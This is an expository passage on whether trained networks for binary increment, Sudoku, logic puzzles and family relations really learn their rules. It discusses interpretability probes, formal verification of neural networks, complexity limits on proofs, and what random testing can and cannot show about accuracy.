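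Zhang and colleagues trained small Transformers to add one to a binary number. The usual recursive method starts with the last digit. If it is 0, it becomes 1 and the method stops. If it is 1, it becomes 0 and the method repeats on the remaining digits, so 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve). In the trained network, one attention head in the last layer focused on the digit just before the final run of zeros and stayed on it until the end of the answer. The researchers call it a "recursion head", and it does look like part of a recursive procedure.

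They then interfered with the network while it was writing its answer. When they changed some of the digits it had already written, it could still complete the rest correctly. When they instead changed the position vector of the digit before the run of zeros, the network started the recursive part of the answer in response. It was relying more on positions than on digits. From such tests, they reconstructed the following method:

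1. Work out how many digits the answer will have and where to stop copying.
2. Copy the beginning of the number up to that point.
3. Write a single 1, and then write 0s until the answer has the right length.

For 1011, the network copies the first 1, then writes another 1 and two 0s. The answer, 1100, is correct, but the network did not get it by repeating a step on a shorter number, as a recursive method would. Zhang and colleagues tested their reconstruction by using it to predict the network's errors, and it correctly predicted up to 91% of the failures on this task. Predicting failures is a much stronger test of an explanation than checking whether a picture looks right.

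Their results also show that a successful reconstruction of one network's algorithm may not apply to another network. Changing the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) appeared to make the network learn a different algorithm, and reversing the order of the digits also led to a different one. On a harder task, listing the contents of a tree-shaped structure, one network could learn a single step of the recursion well, but another with the same training setup failed to learn the whole procedure. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), a follow-up, concludes that Transformers trained on inputs and outputs learned shortcuts and did not fully encode the recursion, even though suitable weights exist for inputs up to a limited length.

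### A Sudoku network that people can partly read

Researchers have had more success with a different type of Sudoku network. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) studied a Transformer with eight separate layers that writes its solution one digit at a time, like a language model. It learned from the step-by-step records of a conventional solver, including the solver's wrong guesses and backtracking. The network solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

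Kniazev and Fijalkow trained 243 linear probes to find out what information the network keeps, one for each digit in each row, column and box. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as "there is a 7 in the third row", from the network's internal vectors. In the middle layers, these probes were always right, while probes for the digit in a particular cell reached only about 80% accuracy. The network thus seems to organise the board by its constraints more than by its cells. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) had reported related evidence from a similar network. The network's candidate digits for an empty cell closely matched the solver's list, although training never supplied these lists.

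A successful probe shows that the information is there but not that the network uses it. Kniazev and Fijalkow showed that the network does use it by changing its internal vectors along the directions that correspond to the probes. On 300 boards where the network was about to place a digit, they altered the vectors as if that digit were already present in the cell's row, column and box. At the fourth layer, the score for the move fell by about 25 points, from an average of 16.8, and the network's first choice changed on more than 99% of the boards.

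Kniazev and Fijalkow also examined what attention heads do with the cells they attend to, which Yang and colleagues' maps do not show. One head attends mainly to the three middle columns. If a digit is already in one of these columns, the head lowers the digit's score throughout that column, and if the digit is missing, it raises the score. This is close to the rule that a digit can't repeat in a column. When they replaced the head's output with its average over many puzzles, the scores of illegal moves rose by 1.43 in those columns and fell slightly in the others. The rise was 1.69 for a head that covers the bottom three rows and 0.94 for one that covers the central box. Scores are logarithmic, so these increases make an illegal move between 2.6 and 5.4 times as likely relative to a move whose score stays the same, which means that a single head discourages illegal moves but doesn't rule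 them out.

The clearest part of the mechanism handles "naked singles", which are empty cells with only one possible digit left. Of the 3,456 units in the last MLP, 91 each respond when one particular cell becomes a naked single. Before these units act, the correct digit already has the highest score for that cell in 98.8% of cases. The unit then raises the scores of all nine digits about equally, so the network fills this cell and the correct digit still has the highest score. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this on 1,000 boards with at least two naked singles. When they disabled the unit or units for the cell the network was about to fill, the probability of that move fell by 0.59, while the score for another naked single hardly changed.

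This is good evidence for how the network makes one common kind of move, but the abstract goes too far in calling the result an end-to-end account. The study covers naked singles, the easiest step in Sudoku, but doesn't explain how the network finds a digit that has only one possible place left in a row, or how it guesses and backtracks. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they studied only one network and did not fully explain how its heads select the cells they attend to. They also knew the network had to learn naked singles, because the solver that produced the training records always filled those in first. The Recurrent Transformer is trained only on puzzles and finished solutions, so researchers have no list of steps to look for in it.

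The rule "If a cell has only one possible digit, put it there" is lifted, meaning that it uses a variable to cover every cell. Even in the part people could read, the network stores this rule separately for each of the 81 cells, using one unit for 71 of them and two each for the other ten. Verifying the rule would require checking all 91 units, because one could be right while another was wrong.

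### Looking inside the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

HRM resembles the Recurrent Transformer more closely, and it also learns only from puzzles and finished solutions. Two studies from 2026 tried to find out how it works.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed the network's state from round to round on individual puzzles. On a single difficult puzzle, the error typically drops to a fairly low level, stays there for many rounds and then suddenly falls to zero, if it ever reaches zero. Averaging over many puzzles hides these sudden drops, so the error appears to decrease steadily. In some failures, the network settled into a state that no longer changed, even though the answer was wrong. Ren and Liu call such a state a spurious fixed point.

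Ren and Liu started the network from many different states on one puzzle. It moved towards either the correct state or a wrong one, usually whichever was closer. They also counted conflicts, meaning surplus digits in each row, column and box. Along the path from the wrong state to the correct one, conflicts rose slightly before falling to zero, so a process that only reduced conflicts would get stuck at the wrong state. This might explain the failures, but Ren and Liu warn that it's too early to say that HRM works by minimising conflicts.

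Ren and Liu also found that HRM could fail on very easy puzzles, which they made by erasing one row or even a single cell from completed grids. The network kept a stable answer on these only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it found the solution and then changed it, and sometimes it got a grid with one empty cell wrong in every round. It could also overwrite the clues, because its structure doesn't force it to preserve them. These failures are strong evidence that HRM had not learned a general rule for eliminating digits, because such a rule would fill the last empty cell in a row with the only digit left. Its training puzzles were all very hard, and it had little practice with nearly finished ones. When they added copies of the training puzzles with some of the blanks filled in, these failures disappeared, and accuracy on difficult puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

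Another experiment tested whether the network treats all digits alike. A solver that applied the same rule to every digit would either solve both a puzzle and a copy with its 3s and 7s swapped, or solve neither. Ren and Liu gave HRM nine copies of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, and took a majority vote among the attempts that the network had marked as finished. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%, so the network must often have solved one version of a puzzle and failed on another, even though its training data had included relabelled puzzles. Combining the relabelling with the easier training puzzles and with votes among ten versions of the network saved during training raised accuracy to 96.9%.

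Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. Their experiments support the more specific claim that its success depends on the starting point and on irrelevant features of the puzzle. It is less clear whether this should be called guessing, because the answer could change suddenly after a long period of useful work that hadn't yet affected the output, and their pictures show only two of the state's many dimensions.

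*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* describes HRM as refining a solution step by step. Its graph shows errors falling on average over many puzzles, which doesn't contradict Ren and Liu's results for single puzzles. Exchanging states between puzzles gives more useful evidence. When the state of HRM's slow module came from a different puzzle, the network's answer shifted towards that other puzzle and even replaced some of the clues. The state therefore holds information about the particular solution the network is working on.

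The study then used linear probes to look for the constraints inside this state. After the last round, the probes predicted with 87% to 88% accuracy whether a cell broke the row, column or box rule. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many cells broke a rule, because a probe that always predicted "no" would be right about every cell that didn't. Removing the directions found by the probes had little effect on the answers, and removing random directions had a similar effect. In Kniazev and Fijalkow's network, by contrast, altering directions found by probes changed nearly every move.

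A sparse autoencoder, a more flexible method, gave a similar result. It is a second network that learns to describe each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large collection. In language models, such features often correspond to recognisable concepts. In HRM, removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 3.6 percentage points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Disabling the slow module's whole state in every round lowered it by 19.3 points. The network therefore uses the information in that state, but neither method found a small set of features that contains it.

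HRM's training might have been responsible, since it unusually adjusts the weights using only the last update in each round. So the study trained another version that took the earlier updates into account. Removing features did far more damage to this version, but removing the 50 most active features still did about as much damage as removing 50 random ones (a loss of 29.64 points compared with 29.63). The study suggests that a single state may have to hold the clues, the constraints and the current solution, which would favour mixing them together. Possibly, too, the most important features are not the most active ones, and a better ranking would find them.

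It isn't clear which of these outcomes to expect for the Recurrent Transformer. Its heads separate rows, columns and boxes about as neatly as those in the network that Kniazev and Fijalkow could partly read. But like HRM, it uses repeated updates and is trained only on solutions, and either could spread the information about digits across its vectors. Finding out would require altering those vectors and checking which constraints its answers start to violate.

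## Why is it hard to prove that the network follows the rule?

A program called a verifier can prove facts about a network without anyone understanding the network's weights. It works through the arithmetic to show that no allowed input can produce a certain output. In 2026 the best verifier settled 94% of the main problems in an annual competition, but none of those problems involved a Neural Logic Machine or a Recurrent Transformer. Some questions about such networks can't be settled by any general algorithm. Others could be settled in principle but would take too much computation, and a few look feasible but haven't been tried.

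### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, limits on its inputs and a condition on its output. It tries either to prove that the condition holds for all inputs within the limits or to find a counterexample. Many verifiers are designed for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a small one:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
m  = (x1 + x2 + h1 + h2) / 2
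```

The output m is the larger of the two inputs. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that m never exceeds 1.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 are at most 1, and m is at most (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because h1 and h2 can't both be 1 at once.

A better method tracks how the values depend on the inputs. For u between −1 and 1, ReLU(u) is at most (u + 1)/2. Adding the resulting bounds for h1 and h2 cancels x1 and x2, leaving h1 + h2 ≤ 1. Now m is at most 1.5, which is still not enough.

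The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 is 0 and m equals x1. Otherwise, h1 is 0 and m equals x2. Neither x1 nor x2 can exceed 1, so m can't either, which completes the proof.

The best current tools combine linear bounds and case splitting in this way, a method known as branch and bound, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. An earlier verifier, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented in *Reluplex*, treats the network as a system of linear equations and inequalities plus one constraint for each ReLU. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), this verifier lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate its ReLU constraint, repairs the violations as it goes and splits into cases only when it has to.

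Splitting takes the most computation. Katz and colleagues tested their method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. If every unit could be either on or off, there would be 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, cases. Good bounds often show that a unit is always on or always off, so the verifier doesn't have to split on it.

### Specifications for Sudoku and for grandparents

The condition has to be exact. For Sudoku, let N(P,i) be the digit to which the network gives the highest probability in cell i of puzzle P after its last repetition. A full specification is:

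```
For every puzzle P that has exactly one solution:
    if P has the clue d in cell i, then N(P,i) = d
    if two cells i and j share a row, column or box, then N(P,i) ≠ N(P,j)
```

The last two lines are easy to check for any one output, because there are at most 81 clues and 810 pairs of cells. They are also sufficient, because a full grid that keeps the clues and repeats no digit in any row, column or box is a solution, and P has only one.

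The first line is harder to give to a verifier, which takes simple limits such as "this input lies between 0 and 1". No short list of inequalities describes exactly the puzzles that have one solution. Leaving the condition out doesn't work either, because a puzzle with contradictory clues has no correct answer, so every network would fail.

For grandparents, let N(x,y) be the output of an NLM for two people:

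```
For every family and every two people x and y in it:
    N(x,y) ≥ 0.5 exactly when there is a person z such that
    x is the father or mother of z, and z is the father or mother of y
```

To prove something about every family, we have to define what counts as a family. The network's input consists of arrays of zeros and ones, and most of these don't describe a possible family. We would have to require, for example, that nobody has two fathers and that nobody is their own ancestor. No first-order formula can express the ancestor condition, since a loop of ancestors can have any length. We could drop this condition and try to prove that the network follows the rule even for families with loops. Such a proof would still apply to all real families, but if the attempt failed, the counterexample might be an impossible family, such as one in which a woman is her own great-grandmother.

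Both specifications contain the rule that the network was supposed to learn. Anyone who can write the grandparent specification can also run it as a program, so they have little need for the network. People most need learning for tasks whose rules nobody can write down. In visual Sudoku, for instance, no formula defines which pictures count as a 7.

### Properties that don't require the whole rule

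Some useful properties can be stated without the full rule. One is symmetry. If someone swaps all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku, the answer should change in the same way:

```
N(swap(P), i) = swap(N(P, i))    for every puzzle P and every cell i
```

Eight proofs of this kind, one for each swap of consecutive digits, would cover all 362,880 ways to relabel the digits, because any relabelling is a series of such swaps. Ren and Liu's experiments with relabelled puzzles imply that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model doesn't have this property. An NLM has the corresponding property for objects by design, so nobody has to prove that renaming people leaves their relations unchanged.

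Another property is consistency between answers. If the network fills a blank cell with a 5, entering that 5 as a clue should not change the rest of its answer. This is reasonable to expect for any puzzle with a single solution, even if we don't know its constraints.

Adding an edge to a graph can create a path but never break one, so an NLM that detects paths should be monotone, meaning that its answer never changes from "yes" to "no" when an edge is added. This is quick to prove if none of the network's weights is negative. Expand, Permute, maximum and minimum all preserve order, so raising an input can never lower an output. A trained network can fail this check and still be monotone, because two negative weights in successive layers can cancel.

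All three properties compare two runs of the same network. The older version of the competition's standard specification format could not describe such comparisons, but Ladner and colleagues report that a new version can. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity problems for collision-avoidance networks. The tools are therefore moving towards properties that would be useful here.

Still, these properties are much weaker than correctness. An NLM that outputs "no" for every input is monotone. A network that had learned Sudoku's row and column constraints but not its box constraint could treat all digits alike and give answers that never contradict each other.

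### How hard verification is in general

A property fails when some allowed input produces a forbidden output. Complexity theorists therefore study reachability, the question of whether any allowed input leads to a given kind of output.

This question is NP-complete for ReLU networks when the limits on inputs and outputs are linear inequalities, so it is as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is fast in every case. Katz and colleagues claimed this result in 2017. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. They also showed that the question is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

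Proving that a network follows a rule is hard because a network can represent any list of logical clauses. Take the clause "p or q or not r", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(r − p − q) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network can represent a whole list with one such unit per clause, plus a few units that exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The units can all be 0 only if some assignment makes every clause true, so a verifier that was fast on all networks could quickly decide whether any list of clauses can be satisfied. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built this way because the right answers are known in advance. Half of them were built from lists that no assignment satisfies.

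Sälzer and Lange's repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of on and off units. Once we know which units are on and which are off, only a system of linear inequalities remains, which a computer can solve efficiently.

NLMs use sigmoid units, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly, but the same construction works for them. An NLM can treat p, q and r as predicates that take no objects, compute each clause with one unit, and combine the clauses with another. So as the number of input predicates grows, the question is at least as hard for NLMs, even if there are no objects.

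For some kinds of network, no algorithm can answer the question in all cases, however long it runs. Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved this in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* for networks that pass messages along the edges of a graph and add them up. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved similar results for Transformer encoders, which process a whole input at once, as the Recurrent Transformer does. The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

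| Network | Assumptions | Can an algorithm decide whether some input gives a certain output? |
|---|---|---|
| Message-passing, one answer per graph | Graphs of any size, with enough edges and detailed enough labels | No |
| Message-passing, one answer per node | A limit on the number of neighbours | Yes |
| Transformer encoder | Inputs of any length, attention only to the highest-scoring positions, and sufficiently expressive scores and position vectors | No |
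| The same encoder | A limit on the length of the input | Yes, but the problem is at least NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder | Inputs of any length, but numbers with a fixed number of bits | Yes, but the time needed can grow exponentially or worse |

Limiting the number of neighbours helps because a node's answer depends only on the nodes whose messages can reach it. With three rounds of messages and at most three neighbours per node, the answer depends on at most 22 nodes, however large the graph is.

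The negative results in the table don't apply to the Sudoku networks. The Recurrent Relational Network adds up messages, but always on the same 81 cells, each with 20 neighbours. The Recurrent Transformer also has 81 cells and uses fixed-width numbers. Both have a finite number of possible inputs, so an algorithm could in principle try them all, but this would take too much computation.

### Proofs for families of every size

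An NLM accepts any number of objects, so a proof that it follows the rule for up to a fixed number, such as 50, doesn't cover larger inputs.

A network can be right on every input up to a certain size and still be wrong on a larger one. Suppose each object has eight yes-or-no properties that encode a number from 0 to 255 in binary. An NLM with four layers and a breadth of 2 can check whether every object has a successor, meaning another object whose number is one higher, with 0 following 255. Every object can have a successor only if all 256 numbers occur, so the network answers "no" to every input with between 2 and 255 objects, but "yes" to some inputs with 256. If the right answer was always "no", a proof that covered every input up to 255 objects would miss the error.

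Whether an algorithm can check all sizes at once depends on the network's breadth. As the previous section showed, a trained NLM with true-or-false inputs is equivalent to a formula with as many variables as its breadth. This assumes limited precision, as Luo and colleagues do in their analysis, which is reasonable because computers round numbers. The question is then whether a formula is true of any finite set of objects.

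For breadth 2, an algorithm can always determine whether any input triggers the output. By a classical theorem of logic, if a formula with two variables is true of some set of objects, it is true of one whose size is at most exponential in the length of the formula. The algorithm can therefore calculate this size limit and try every input up to it. If none of them triggers the output, no larger input does either. The example with 256 objects shows that the limit has to grow exponentially, since eight properties were enough to require 2^8 objects.

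For breadth 3, no general algorithm exists. We can show this with square tiles whose edges are coloured, where two tiles may be neighbours only if the touching edges match. Another classical theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every set of tiles, whether copies of them can cover an infinite plane in a repeating pattern. An NLM of breadth 3 can check such a pattern. The objects are the squares of the pattern, and the input states which tile each square has and which square is to the right of it or above it. The network answers "yes" if three conditions hold:

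1. Every square has exactly one square to its right and one above it.
2. Going right and then up leads to the same square as going up and then right.
3. All the touching edges match.

This network answers "yes" on some finite input exactly when the tiles have a repeating pattern. An algorithm that could decide, for every NLM of breadth 3, whether some finite input makes it answer "yes" would also solve the tile problem, which no algorithm can do. The network needs the third variable for the second condition, because it has to consider a square, its neighbour and the diagonally opposite square together.

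Dong and colleagues' grandparent network has a breadth of 3, and the grandparent rule needs three variables. So no general method is guaranteed to determine whether such a network is right for families of every size. A proof may still be possible for one particular network, because the theorem only rules out a single algorithm that works for all of them.

The positive result does not apply to their blocks-world network, even though the network has a breadth of 2 and two variables are enough to express that the agent's preferred move is always valid. The input consists of comparisons such as "x is higher than y", and in a possible blocks world, if a is higher than b and b is higher than c, then a must be higher than c. Expressing this condition takes three variables. We could ask for a proof without it, but the verifier might then reject the network because of an impossible arrangement of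 blocks.

The theorem's limit on the number of objects is also likely to be enormous, so the method may be useless in practice even though it is guaranteed to finish. The limit grows with the number of kinds of object. The blocks-world network computes 56 one-place predicates over its seven layers, so even if each had only two possible values, there could be 2^56 (about 7 × 10^16) kinds.

### Sixty-four passes of attention

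A Recurrent Transformer has a fixed number of possible inputs, but far too many to test. There are about 6.7 × 10^21 completed Sudoku grids. Erasing any one of a grid's 81 cells gives a puzzle with exactly one solution, so there are about 5.4 × 10^23 puzzles with a single blank. A computer that tested a million puzzles per second would need about 17 billion years for these alone.

If the network treated all digits alike, a proof would need to cover only one grid in every 362,880, or 1.8 × 10^16 grids. If the network also gave equivalent answers when someone reflected the grid or reordered its rows or columns in permitted ways, about 5.5 billion grids would remain, and the computer could test all their single-blank puzzles in about five days. But nothing in the Recurrent Transformer guarantees these symmetries, so someone would have to prove them first.

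A verifier would instead try to cover many puzzles at once with bounds, but attention makes this difficult for two reasons. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out that attention multiplies uncertain values by each other, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them only by fixed weights. The softmax that turns scores into attention weights also uses exponentials and division, which *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) notes that exact linear methods can't represent. Verifiers therefore use approximate bounds, so they can fail to prove a true claim, though they never prove a false one.

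Take the earlier example of an attention head that gives a score of 10 to the nine cells in a row and 0 to the other 72. Suppose the verifier knows each score only to within some margin. In the worst case, the scores in the row are all at the bottom of their range and the others are all at the top:

| Margin on each score | Attention that the row is guaranteed to get |
|---|---|
| ±0 | 99.96% |
| ±1 | 99.7% |
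| ±2 | 98.1% |
| ±3 | 87.2% |
| ±4 | 48.0% |
| ±5 | 11.1% |

The last figure is what the row would get if the head spread its attention evenly over the board. Small margins have little effect, but at ±5 the verifier can no longer show that the head attends to the row at all.

For a single softmax, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, give a method for computing the tightest bound possible from the ranges of the scores alone. They proved that the worst case always has each score at either the minimum or maximum of its range. With 81 cells, that would leave 2^81 combinations to check, but they also showed that sorting the cells by their effect on the result reduces the candidates to a number proportional to the number of cells. To get a tighter bound, a verifier would have to account for how the scores depend on one another.

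Repetition makes the loss much worse, because the bounds after one pass are the starting point for the next. If each pass widened the ranges by only 10%, 64 passes would widen them by a factor of about 446. The true values needn't spread out at all for this to happen. Take a block that rotates a pair of numbers:

```
a′ = 0.6·a − 0.8·b
b′ = 0.8·a + 0.6·b
```

A rotation never changes the distance of the point (a, b) from zero, so if a and b start within ±0.001, they stay within ±0.0015 forever. But a verifier that keeps only a separate range for each number multiplies both ranges by 1.4 in every pass. After 64 passes, it can guarantee only that a and b lie within about ±2 million. Linear bounds avoid this problem here because a rotation is linear, but they can't avoid it entirely in a Recurrent Transformer, where every pass includes a softmax, products of uncertain values, and normalisation.

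The ranges are also wide from the start. Competition problems for image classifiers usually allow only a slight change to each pixel. In typed Sudoku, the smallest possible change replaces one symbol with another, which changes the cell's whole content vector. The verifier could consider each possible symbol separately, but doing so for every cell would mean trying all the puzzles.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

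The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won in 2025, when it settled 2,575 problems. Comparing the two totals doesn't measure progress, because the later competition had more groups of problems. Many problems are also fairly easy. A deliberately simple tool that looks for counterexamples and then calculates bounds, without any case splitting, settled 1,551 of the 2026 problems.

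The competition networks have up to 138 million weights, but the Transformers are much smaller. One group of problems uses two image classifiers with two and three layers of attention, three heads per layer, and images cut into 4 or 16 pieces. These classifiers are deliberately shallow and narrow, and they use a type of normalisation that is easier to verify than the usual one. They were also trained to resist small changes to the image. The task is to prove that the classification stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

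These classifiers have 68,000 to 76,000 weights, about a third as many as the main Recurrent Transformer. But the larger of the two computes only a few thousand attention weights per image, while the Recurrent Transformer computes about 1.7 million per puzzle (64 passes, four heads, and 81 × 81 pairs of cells). Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also tested their method on models that classify small images. *Precise Verification of Transformers* describes the area as underexplored. A proof that a Recurrent Transformer solves every Sudoku is therefore well beyond what researchers have demonstrated, although no theorem rules it out.

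When a verifier can't prove or disprove a claim, a search for counterexamples can at least show how far the verifier's bounds could be from the true limit. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* does this for changes to a small Transformer. The verifier finds a range of inputs for which a claim is proven to hold, and an attack searches for the smallest change that breaks the claim. The true limit lies between the two. On a small ReLU network, the bounds matched the exact answer, but no exact answer is available to check the bounds for the network with softmax.

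A completed proof can also be wrong. The verifier may have bugs. In the 2026 verifier competition, the tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Rounding can also cause errors, because many proofs treat the network's numbers as exact. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a specification on one computer but not on another. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

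### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

A proof can use knowledge of how the network works instead of treating it as a black box. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied one-layer Transformers whose task is to output the largest of several numbers.

The most direct proof runs the network on every possible list. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, for example, that would take 16.8 million runs. If researchers have found that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, they can avoid running most of the lists. They use the weights to calculate how strongly each number attracts attention and how much the other numbers could distort the output at worst. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy over all inputs. The minimum can be lower than the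 true accuracy, but it doesn't depend on which inputs were tested.

The method also tests the explanation. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), explanations that match the network more closely give better guarantees and shorter proofs. If an explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the worst case is bad and the guaranteed accuracy is low.

The main obstacle, according to Gross and colleagues, is that a network never matches a simple explanation exactly, and the many small differences have no pattern that allows a short description. The proof has to assume that these differences all combine in the most harmful way, even if they mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might estimate the typical case instead of assuming the worst, but that would give up the guarantee.

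Their networks had a single attention layer, no MLPs and no normalisation. The Recurrent Transformer uses attention, MLPs and normalisation, and repeats them 64 times. Such a proof would also start from an explanation of how the network works, which is missing for the Recurrent Transformer. Among the Sudoku networks, the best candidate for a proof is the one that Kniazev and Fijalkow studied, in which 91 units respond to cells with only one possible digit left. A proof about those units alone would be a much smaller task than a proof about the whole network.

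### Proofs that look feasible

Dong and colleagues tested their NLMs but did not try to prove anything about the trained weights. A proof would be easy for very small families, because a computer could check every possible input. As explained earlier, a pair of people can be related in at most nine ways in the input. Five people form ten pairs, so there are at most 9^10 inputs, or about 3.5 billion. Checking them all at a million per second would take about an hour. Six people have up to 2 × 10^14 inputs, but renaming the people doesn't affect an NLM's answers, so a computer could skip most of these and finish in a few days.

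For some networks, a proof can cover every size. Here is a hand-built grandparent network with two layers:

```
T(x,y,z) = σ( 20·[father(x,z) + mother(x,z) + father(z,y) + mother(z,y)] − 30 )
G(x,y)   = σ( 20·(maximum of T(x,y,z) over all z) − 10 )
```

T depends only on how x is related to z and how z is related to y, so there are at most 9 × 9 = 81 cases to check. In each case, T is above 0.9999 if z is a child of x and a parent of y, and below 0.0001 otherwise. The maximum of any number of values below 0.0001 is also below 0.0001. G is therefore close to 1 if such a person exists and close to 0 if not, regardless of the family's size.

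The same method could be tried on a trained network. For each layer, a program would list the values that every predicate can take, then use them to calculate the possible values in the next layer. This would cover all family sizes at once. The method might fail to verify a correct network, because it would include combinations of values that never occur, and these could multiply from layer to layer. Dong and colleagues' grandparent network is small enough to be a reasonable test case.

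## What can testing show when no proof is available?

Dong and colleagues write in an appendix that they "cannot directly prove the accuracy" of a Neural Logic Machine by looking at its rules, as people can with a traditional ILP system. Instead, they estimated it from random test problems. One trained network solved all 100,000 of the blocks world problems they gave it, and they conclude with 99.7% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.98%.

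The arithmetic supports an even higher figure, but only for problems like the ones in the test. In other experiments, some networks scored almost perfectly on random problems and still applied the wrong rule.

### The arithmetic of 100,000 successes

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the problems that a generator produces. If the problems are independent, the chance that it solves n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. To get a bound with 99.7% confidence, we find the p that makes this chance 0.3%:

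```
(1 − p)^100,000 = 0.003    gives    p ≈ 5.81 / 100,000 = 0.0058%
```

The accuracy is therefore at least 99.994%. If it were lower, a test of this size would produce at least one failure more than 99.7% of the time.

Dong and colleagues used the Chernoff bound, a general formula that is less exact than calculating the chance directly. If we expect μ failures, the true chance of seeing none is about e^(−μ), but the bound guarantees only that it is at most e^(−μ/2). A looser version of the bound gives e^(−μ/3).

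| Method | Expected failures at which the chance of none is 0.3% | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 5.8 | 99.994% |
| Chernoff bound, e^(−μ/2) | 11.6 | 99.988% |
| Chernoff bound, e^(−μ/3) | 17.4 | 99.983% |

The published figure matches the last row, so they may have used that version. If the accuracy were 99.98%, we would expect 20 failures in 100,000 problems, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 500 million.

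The paper's other scores come from much smaller tests of 1,000 random problems each. A perfect result on 1,000 problems shows only that accuracy is at least about 99.4%, at the same confidence. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many problems, so confirming that a network fails less than once in a million problems would take 5.8 million successes in a row.

### Problems that the generator rarely produces

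The guarantee covers one trained network. Another training run would need its own test, and six of the ten blocks-world runs didn't pass the final exam. The guarantee also covers only the problem sizes in the test, and Dong and colleagues don't give the number of blocks. Success means reaching the target within four moves per block, so with 50 blocks an agent could waste more than 100 moves and still pass.

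A more serious limit is that the generator almost never produces a single tower when there are many blocks. It gives each new block an equal chance of going on the ground or on any existing stack, so 50 blocks usually form about nine stacks. They form a single tower only if all 49 blocks after the first land on the stack instead of the ground. The chance of this is one in 2^49, or about one in 560 trillion, so a test with 100,000 problems of this size would almost certainly not include one. With 12 blocks, the chance is one in 2,048, so about 49 of 100,000 problems would start from a single tower.

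The test can also bound the failure rate for users whose problems differ from the generator's. If no problem is more than k times as likely for the user as in the test, the failure rate on the user's problems is at most k times the rate on the generator's. For k = 100, the bound of 0.0058% becomes 0.58%, which may still be acceptable. For a user who always starts with a tower of 50 blocks, k is about 560 trillion, so the test gives no useful bound.

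The network may well have learned a rule that works for tall towers, since it applies the same weights to every block. But the 100,000 successes provide no direct evidence either way.

### Near-perfect scores with the wrong rule

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested whether a good score on random problems means that a network has learned to reason. The network had to decide whether a statement follows from the facts and rules in a simple logic puzzle, written in English. A puzzle might state that Alice is kind, that she is brave if she is kind, and that she is famous if she is brave and rich. "Alice is brave" follows, but "Alice is famous" doesn't, because nothing establishes that she is rich.

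Each puzzle has between 5 and 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and at most three conditions per rule. A puzzle's depth, from 0 to 6, is the number of reasoning steps it requires. The network was BERT, a Transformer widely used for language tasks at the time. Zhang and colleagues first set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carries out one step of reasoning. This version solved every puzzle of depth up to 10, so BERT can represent the correct procedure.

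They then trained BERT on examples, which they generated in two ways. In the "rules first" method, they chose random facts and rules and worked out what followed. In the "labels first" method, they decided at random which adjectives should be true and then chose facts and rules to fit. Both methods can produce every possible puzzle, but with different probabilities. The table gives the accuracy at four depths:

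| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
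| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

A network that had learned the rules of logic would do equally well on every row. A network trained on both kinds of puzzle did well on both, but it did worse when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed how they generated the test puzzles.

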